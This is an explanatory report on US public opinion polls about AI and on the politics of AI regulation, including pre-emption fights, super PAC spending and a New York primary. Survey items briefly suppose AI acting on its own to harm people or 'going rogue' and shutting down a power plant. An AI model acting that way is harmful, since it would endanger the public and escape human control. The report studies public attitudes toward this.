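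Polls taken after the alarm of September 2026 show that Democrats are now the more worried party, but the size of the gap varies. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64 percent of Americans, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, think AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The two surveys that seemed to conflict both came from the polling company YouGov. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans call AI's risks "very serious". The other survey asked 2,051 adults about many hopes and fears, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that one difference between optimists and pessimists was whether they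 expected AI to take jobs. The gap between the parties probably varies because many Republicans worry about AI but fewer of them worry intensely, so a question that counts only the strongest answer shows a wider gap than a milder question does.

### Threats to humanity

Pollsters have asked in at least three ways whether AI threatens humanity. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank that favors caution, had YouGov survey 1,001 voters. Three in four of both Democrats and Republicans believed AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In April 2025 political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether AI *will* threaten the future of humanity. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 56 percent thought so, including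 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked how high the risk of human extinction was. A third of Americans called it high, including 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

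Differences in question wording explain these numbers better than a real drop in fear of extinction. In date order, the numbers appear to show that fear falling by more than half in three years, while the warnings grew much louder. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly agree that AI "could eventually" threaten the species. A threat to "the future of humanity" might mean mass unemployment or the loss of basic skills such as writing. Only the last question names both the outcome and a degree of risk, but it leaves "high" undefined. Someone who shares the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade might call that high, or might reserve the word for a chance above 50 percent.

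Respondents to the ABC poll were much less likely to see a high risk of extinction than of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), eliminating many jobs (65 percent), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62 percent) or increasing economic inequality (54 percent). Still, a third of adults saw a high risk of extinction, a belief that most politicians treated as eccentric a few years ago.

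More people worry about loss of control short of extinction. Most respondents to the CBS survey feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more feared that people would use the models to harm others. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most in both parties agreed. That finding is weaker than it looks, because the question mentioned no trade-offs and it would be surprising if many people had called human control unimportant.

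### Regulation and trust in the regulator

Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the parties still differ noticeably. Eichen and colleagues found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, and described the parties as "of one mind". The 12-point gap is small for American politics, but not negligible. They also found that party had no significant effect after controlling for ideology, income, age and other characteristics. However, ideology is a large part of what separates the parties, so controlling for it removes much of the gap between them.

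The gap is about twice as wide when the question is about what the government has done so far. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, found that 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. A similar question in the ABC poll in October got almost the same answers (80, 66 and 54 percent). Unlike a question about the principle of strict regulation, this one calls for a judgment of whoever is in office. In 2026 that was President Trump, and 92 percent of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI.

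Anderson and Bishop report that in a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats, so Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country. A Democrat can therefore want much stricter rules while doubting that the present government would write good ones, and a Republican who is satisfied with the regulator can still see a need for regulation.

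The Annenberg researchers also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight (on immigration, inflation and the economy it was 75 or 76), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center presents it as a sign that AI is relatively free of polarization. The comparison with other issues is fair, but the result also shows how quickly agreement disappears when a policy question names two politicians.

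People agree more that someone should oversee AI than on who it should be. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported on a December 2025 survey that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose among several possible overseers. Voters split between the technology industry itself (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent), while 11 percent chose the president. In the 2023 survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 82 percent had said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Some of the difference may reflect a change in opinion, but it is also easier to reject executives when the question doesn't require choosing an alternative, such as Congress.

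### Opinions of AI and the companies that make it

Democrats view AI and most of the firms behind it more negatively than Republicans do. In a March 2026 NBC News poll of voters, Republicans were evenly split between positive and negative views of AI, while Democrats were more negative, according to an NBC article that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. Bill McInturff, the Republican on NBC's polling team, thought the issue was "up for grabs" between the parties.

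The Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of company reputations published in May 2026, shows that the partisan divide is recent. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had quarreled publicly with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, was the exception. Its gap was one point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The scores probably reflect opinions of a firm's politics as well as its products, because Democrats reacting only to the technology should have marked Anthropic down along with the others.

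The table collects the main results. A positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56 | 49 | +7 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60 | 53 | +7 |
| Government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66 | 54 | +12 |
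| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 40 | 24 | +16 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 63 | 47 | +16 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 77 | 53 | +24 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | +24 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 66 | 36 | +30 |
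| Trusts the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36 | 54 | −18 |

The dates of these polls matter because the parties were still moving apart between the first and the last. But the partisan gap also varies by question among the October 2026 polls, so timing cannot explain all of the variation. In the table, the gap tends to be small when people say whether AI frightens them, larger when they judge the government, and largest when the harm is one that Democrats have complained about for decades in other settings.

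### Slower, but ahead of China

Polls provide good evidence that the public wants AI development to slow down, though the size of the majority depends on the alternatives offered. Fox News gave respondents two options, careful development to manage risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China, and eight in ten chose careful development. AP-NORC included "about right" as a middle option, which 27 percent chose, while 64 percent said the pace was too fast. Pew Research Center's earlier *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), with 5,119 respondents, also found that a majority thought AI was advancing too quickly.

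Few people want a complete stop. In the CBS survey, most respondents preferred to slow down, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. These answers are compatible if China also slows down, which is roughly the aim of Bernie Sanders's proposed treaty, but there is no sign that most respondents had this in mind. More likely, they agreed with each statement because it sounded reasonable on its own. Campaigners on either side could mislead people by quoting only one of these results, even if they quoted it accurately.

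Polls on data centers have a similar problem. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. In October, the ABC poll found 72 percent opposed to one in their community, including 81 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. Opposition had certainly grown. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split. But some of the rise from 49 to 72 percent must come from the neutral option, because the ABC figures leave hardly anyone in the middle.

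### Age, sex and income

Young Americans use AI the most, and their concern about it has grown fastest. In 2021, 31 percent of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. That share rose to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026, according to Tynes (2026), in *Pew*. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, those under 30 were about as concerned as people in their thirties and forties and those over 65.

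On other questions, young people are the most negative group. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. In NBC's March survey, negative views outnumbered positive ones by 44 points among voters aged 18 to 34. Worry about jobs seems to be one reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. In the Axios Harris survey, 42 percent of the youngest adults expected AI to harm the job prospects and wages of people like them, as did 37 percent of baby boomers. Many boomers have retired, which suggests that some people answered with the country in mind rather than themselves.

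Women are more wary of AI than men. NBC found a balance of minus 41 among women aged 18 to 49 and plus 2 among men over 50. The December Fox News poll found women more likely to choose careful development, and a November Fox News survey of 1,005 voters found men more likely to call AI a good thing for their jobs, their daily lives and society. Because women and the young also lean Democratic, some of the partisan gap may be due to age and sex, and some of the age and sex gaps may be due to partisanship. Published tables that show one characteristic at a time cannot separate these effects.

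Income and education have a less obvious pattern. In every respect that Fox News asked about, college graduates were at least 10 points more likely than other voters to see AI as good, with the largest gap (15 points) on their current job. Voters who described themselves as upper class were among the few groups in NBC's poll with a slightly favorable view of AI. Yet in the December Fox News poll, 49 percent of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to widen income inequality, compared with 37 percent of those earning less. Better-off voters apparently like AI and expect people like themselves to gain from it.

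### Ideology, worldview and religion

The theory of *cultural cognition*, which the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan did most to develop, would predict a partisan divide over AI. It holds that people judge dangers in ways that fit their group's values. Its researchers place people on two scales, from hierarchy to equality and from individualism to community. People who value individual enterprise tend to play down hazards that would justify restricting business, while those who value equality tend to take them seriously.

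Some of the AI evidence fits the theory. Of the risks for which ABC News reported party figures in its October poll, economic inequality, the harm most offensive to egalitarians, had the widest partisan gap, at 30 points. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, Balara found "rare bipartisan agreement" that AI would widen the income gap, with more than four in ten in each party expecting it. The difference may reflect the ten months of argument between the polls, or their wording. Fox News asked what people expected, while ABC asked about a "risk". Republicans may expect more inequality without regarding it as a danger, which is what the theory predicts.

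The theory does not easily explain the timing. People's basic values change slowly, yet concern among liberal Democrats rose by 18 points in three years, and in 2023 they were no more worried than other Democrats. Their values could have produced this rise only if something had changed what AI stood for. Party and ideology are also imperfect proxies for the values the theory describes. In the seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg, left-right ideology did not predict support for AI regulation.

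A survey by the Institute for Family Studies shows that conservatives are far from united on AI. The institute, a conservative-leaning group that studies marriage and childhood, questioned almost 6,200 voters, many of them in five Republican states and in Michigan. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes an experiment in which each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI and said whether that position made them more likely to vote for the candidate. Positions included making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, and speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Each respondent saw a random combination of party and position, so differences between the groups should reflect the candidate's position rather than the kind of voter who read about it.

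Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would hold companies liable for harming children. Republicans nationally were about neutral toward candidates who supported pre-emption, the federal limit on state AI laws, but those in the states with larger samples were more negative, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. Based on this, the Institute for Family Studies warned in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* that such policies are a "political loser" for Republicans.

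The institute had campaigned against pre-emption before it ran the survey. Random assignment keeps that interest from biasing the comparison, but it doesn't show how many votes would change, since voters in a real election weigh a candidate's whole record. Toscano and Stone advise taking such reports "with a grain of salt". Their other evidence needs more caution. They count 71 percent of voters as negative about AI, but respondents could choose only between "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" and "exciting", and half of the negative answers were the milder "concerning". They also conclude that Americans are skeptical of accelerationism, but 35 percent agreed with David Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its AI companies win, while 21 percent disagreed. Only Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split voters evenly.

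This survey and Pew's describe different parts of the Republican Party. Conservative Republicans have become less worried about AI in general, and in the ABC poll 80 percent of Republicans who identify with MAGA approved of Trump's handling of it. Approval was 49 percent among other Republicans, who make up about four in ten of the party. A voter can approve of Trump's handling of AI and still want companies punished for the harm it does. In the institute's survey, 70 percent of voters wanted a company punished if its chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, and 69 percent wanted major penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant.

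There is much less evidence on religion. The institute tested a statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 60 percent agreed, the highest share for any statement it tested. However, the researchers removed the names from the statements, and an atheist could easily agree with this one. The result shows that moral language about AI is popular, but not that believers worry more than other people or that the Pope has changed anyone's mind.

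### Other countries

Outside the United States, too, people differ more over whether they trust government to regulate AI than over whether AI should be regulated. A KPMG study published in February 2023 found that 71 percent of people across 17 countries thought regulation necessary. According to Axios, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI ranged from 86 percent in China to 45 percent in Britain, with India at 70 percent, Singapore at 60 percent, the United States at 49 percent and Japan at 47 percent. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust their government. But people in India and Singapore, two fast-growing Asian economies, were also more confident than people in the three rich democracies, where complaints about government are common. The American partisan gap in trust may be one case of a broader pattern, in which people's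 trust in AI regulation follows their trust in the state.

### How much the issue matters to voters

Strong opinions about AI do not necessarily affect how people vote. Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that the share of Americans naming AI as a top issue rose from 7 to 21 percent in a year. Other polls from the same period gave very different results. When NBC News asked voters in October 2026 for the single most important issue facing the country, 3 percent chose AI data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a few weeks later, a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote.

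These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a voter can pick only one most important issue but can call any number of things a major factor. In Wisconsin, voters strongly opposed data centers but still ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In the institute's survey of voters with children, parents could name several worries about their children's future. AI's effect on the children's job prospects was named by 38 percent, well behind health (51 percent) and crime (50 percent) but ahead of climate change (21 percent).

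Reason argues that even the 3 percent understates the issue, because voters' chief complaint about data centers is the price of electricity, and many of them told NBC that the cost of living came first. Reason seems right about the complaint, but voters could equally have been angry about prices and blamed data centers because they were a convenient target. In that case, they would have blamed something else if no data centers had been built.

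Sponsored polls are least reliable on this subject, because the sponsor usually wants politicians to believe that its issue wins elections. After the midterms, Climate Power, a clean-energy campaign group, released a survey by Hart Research. Voters in closely fought districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). They also said, by 56 to 20 percent, that Trump and Republicans had put data centers "ahead of the American people". Hart is an established firm (the Democratic half of NBC's polling team), and the answers are probably genuine, but the second question was worded like an attack advertisement. The ABC poll in October had let people answer that they trusted neither party on AI, and 49 percent did, leaving Democrats ahead by only 7 points.

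### What one exit poll can show

In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56 percent of those who voted for Congress said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, The Free Press Journal reported. Of that group, 65 percent chose Democrats. These figures alone do not show that AI helped Democrats win.

The first step is to find out how everyone else voted. Democrats won about 56 percent of the national House vote and Republicans 42 percent, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). (The two figures of 56 percent are a coincidence.) Take 100 typical voters. Of these, 56 called AI a major factor, and 65 percent of 56 is about 36, so they supplied 36 Democratic votes. Democrats had 56 votes in all, which leaves about 20 from the remaining 44 voters:

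(56 − 0.65 × 56) ÷ 44 ≈ 0.45

Democrats won about 65 percent of voters who said AI mattered and 45 percent of those who said it did not. These figures are approximate because they combine an exit poll with the official count, but the 20-point difference is too large to be explained by rounding.

This pattern still doesn't show that AI changed any votes, because people who already intended to vote Democratic may have been more likely to say that AI mattered. Voters' opinions of Trump alone could produce the whole pattern. Some 53 percent of House voters strongly disapproved of him, and they backed Democrats by 89 points, according to The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*. That means roughly 94 percent of them voted Democratic. To match the national total, about 13 percent of everyone else must have done so too.

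Suppose that AI had no effect on anyone's vote, but that 68 percent of the strong disapprovers and 43 percent of the others called it a major factor. Among 100 voters, 56 would then cite AI, made up of 36 strong disapprovers and 20 others. About 34 of these disapprovers and 3 of the others vote Democratic, which is 65 percent of the 56 when calculated before rounding. Among the remaining voters, 45 percent vote Democratic. These results match the real figures exactly, even though the example assumes AI changed no votes. The assumed shares are not far-fetched, since the 25-point difference between them is about the same as the partisan gap when YouGov asked whether AI's risks were very serious.

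Other characteristics could explain part of the same pattern. Voters under 30 backed Democrats by 48 points and women by 19, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026), and both groups view AI negatively. About three-quarters of House voters thought the economy was in bad shape, and they favored Democrats by 40 points. A voter angry about an electricity bill might blame Trump, data centers or both, and it's impossible to tell from the exit poll which came first.

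People are also bad at identifying their own motives. Someone who chose a party years ago and saw advertisements about data centers all autumn may sincerely report that data centers were a major factor. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the 56 percent includes people who fear superintelligence, people who object to a data center near their home, and perhaps some who want more AI and more data centers.

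None of this proves that AI had no effect. To find out, a pollster would need to interview the same people in the spring and after the election, and check whether those who became worried about AI were more likely to change sides than similar people who did not. The closest evidence in the exit polls is about Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most of them said they opposed a new data center in their area, and most of them voted Republican anyway.

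## Which politicians, movements and donors have taken sides

### The fight over state AI laws

The 2025 attempt to ban states from regulating AI for ten years failed because Republicans split over it. They had enough Senate votes to pass the budget bill containing the ban without any Democrats. The ban had gone through the House almost unnoticed, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it was there.

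Conservatives objected for several reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the clause would undo a child-protection law the state had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote with 16 other Republican governors that they could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had wanted to remove the clause from the start, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin joined him. Democrats such as Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey also opposed it but could not have stopped it alone.

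Budget bills have to deal with spending and revenue, so the clause's supporters wrote it as a condition on funding from a federal broadband program. The program would have offered $500 million for AI development, but not to states that heavily regulated AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Democrats thought the wording would also let the government take back part of the $42.45 billion already in the program.

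Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the clause's main backer, tried to save it by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the ban to five years and add some exemptions. That deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the clause, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on July 1. The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realized the clause lacked the votes to pass, so nearly all its supporters must have voted to remove it knowing it would fail anyway.

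Republican leaders soon tried again, considering a ban in the annual defense bill, but gave up in December 2025. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Only Congress can pre-empt state laws, so the order also asked for a bill, which was to spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*, 2026). The child safety exemption would have met Paxton's objection.

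The most serious attempt at a compromise came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them free to regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and pay independent auditors to check them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan proposed turning the bill's limit on the states into a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The industry may well decide that a minimum standard is of little use, since companies would still face different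 rules in different states.

### The Trump administration and the tech right

The Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry fear losing to China, and they want one light national standard and quick approval for data centers. Trump has written that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a Trump donor, calls the other side the "BBC", for Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party.

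China also divides this bloc. Someone who thinks an audit could make America lose the AI race should presumably also worry about selling chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records released in November by a Republican committee chairman showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, though none had shipped by then. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions to the defense bill.

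The administration has moved a little on the safety of the models themselves. On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary controls at the last minute, and critics blamed his friends in Silicon Valley. He later signed an order under which developers can choose to share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had specified 90 days, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*.

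### Critics on the right

Among right-wing critics, Hawley and Paxton talk mostly about children, DeSantis about the rights of states, and Bannon about jobs and the danger of the technology itself. Religious conservatives often have a more basic objection. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that it comes from the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. But some religious leaders are much less hostile to AI. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to speed up "responsibly".

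The bloc made its clearest demand in a May 2026 letter to Trump, organized by Humans First, a group that campaigns against the AI companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The signatories included Bannon, Steinhauser, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and dozens of pastors and local activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They wanted the government to test powerful models and approve them before release, and compared this to controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft. Even officials who favored testing had not supported government approval, according to SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. On this question, the populist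 right is therefore asking for more than many moderate Democrats.

All of them have to oppose Trump's policy without opposing Trump, which they usually do by blaming his advisers. Toscano told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the policy was unpopular because David Sacks represented "Big Tech". The May letter praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" while asking him to reverse himself. This may be good tactics, but it leaves the movement dependent on Trump's willingness to change his mind.

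Nationalism also limits how far these critics can cooperate with their allies on the left. In October 2026 Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Sanders could accept the export controls, since his own data center bill includes some. But he also wants a treaty with China, which would require treating the Chinese government as a partner on at least this issue.

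### Critics on the left

The left worries mainly about jobs, electricity bills and the power of the very rich, though Sanders also fears human extinction. The bill that he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in the spring of 2026 would stop data center construction until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and keep it from pushing up utility prices. Transformer complained that the bill never defines "safe" and has no plan for reaching an international agreement. Bannon endorsed the bill, but The Jerusalem Post last reported only 14 Democratic supporters in the House and no co-sponsors in the Senate.

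Local environmental groups have driven much of this bloc's activism. In Memphis, Black-led organizations including Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the air pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data center and the lack of public oversight. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the current opposition to data centers to that campaign and describes it as part of a long struggle over who has to live beside polluting industry. These groups want a say in whether companies build such facilities in their communities.

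Here the conflict with AI safety advocates is practical. A company could satisfy a neighborhood by running its data center on clean power or building it somewhere else, and still train the same model. Testing the model would not lower the neighbors' electricity bills. A national moratorium would serve both groups for a while because it would slow the growth of computing power, but they would want different things in return for lifting it.

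The left also objects to the industry's money, whichever company it comes from. Ocasio-Cortez has asked Democrats to refuse all donations from the AI industry. According to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026), AI and cryptocurrency groups repeatedly sided with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC to help centrists in Democratic primaries. Their advertisements rarely mentioned AI, cryptocurrency or Israel.

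### Safety organizations and companies

Organizations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety worry most about humans losing control of AI. Most of those that lobby Congress ask for mandatory testing, openness about risks and freedom for states to legislate, which is much less than the permanent ban that the group Stop AI wants. Their efforts to work with both parties have lost them allies on the left. In March 2026 a super PAC belonging to Public First, a pro-regulation network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, but many on the left wanted her progressive opponent, Nida Allam, to win. The safety side saw the spending as support for a useful ally, while Allam's supporters saw an AI company's money defeat one of their own.

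The companies mostly want to avoid 50 sets of rules. Their complaint has some basis, since state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Those figures come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate deserves much less weight, because most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI and it rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted.

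Anthropic has broken with other AI companies by paying for a campaign for regulation. OpenAI is divided. Sam Altman backed a slower pace, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to the super PAC that fights state AI laws. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because employees objected strongly.

### Joint statements and a bill to ban superintelligence

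People from several of these blocs have signed two joint statements. The Future of Life Institute published one in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama.

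A broader declaration, which labor unions and a conservative think tank joined, followed in March 2026. Its headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was no other issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were fighting for the same thing. The newspaper added that the new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

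The two documents show that any coalition has to trade off specific demands against broad support. The first contains one drastic demand, so it is clear what its signers support. The second covers more subjects in vaguer terms, which probably made it easier for unions to join and harder to know what they had agreed to. Neither obliges anyone to vote for a particular bill.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, tried to turn the first idea into law in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that it would criminalize AI that people already use. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower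 ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would only require companies to disclose such work and submit to audits. Democrats who agree about the danger may therefore still spend much of 2027 arguing over whether to ban the work or require disclosure and audits.

### The two super PAC networks

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties.

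Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network, which consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs. The nonprofit said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* put its gifts at $40 million by September. Anthropic is the largest known donor, but if these figures are right, it supplied only a quarter of the money raised by June.

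The other donors are mostly unknown, because the law does not require this kind of nonprofit to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found this ironic in a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more open. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also barred the use of its money on elections. This condition probably matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic's gift pays for a group's lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

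Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars. Sledge used federal election records to count spending in the primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It covers all AI super PACs, including several outside the two networks, but only in races for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* used Public First's own figure for its share of the total. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, also counted spending by the cryptocurrency groups.

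| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| At least $117 million | Both networks ($63 million for Public First, $54 million for Leading the Future) | NDTV Profit |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups together | White |

The gap between $79 million and $117 million is the hardest to explain. Part of it must be money spent outside congressional races. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida. A group's own total may also include costs that federal records don't count as spending for or against a candidate. The federal records are more reliable for comparing the two sides in Congress.

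Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but federal filings two months later showed a little over $75 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). NDTV Profit described the $140 million as "committed", which would explain most of the difference. Brockman's change of mind shows that donors do not always pay what they promise.

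### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires leading AI companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious failures. He was running for Congress in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district, so the June 2026 primary was likely to decide the seat.

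The group spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to most press accounts, or $13.2 million, according to a count of federal records cited by HR NEWS (2026). Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both groups is consistent with the lower figure. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, with about 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 percent when most of the votes had been counted.

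It's not clear that the industry's $8 million campaign against Bores caused his defeat. Weigel reported that Bores was far from the front of the field when the attacks began, and that he used them to present himself as the candidate the industry feared. Lasher, who won, had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, as well as $10 million from a super PAC that Bloomberg backed. Lasher also supports AI regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

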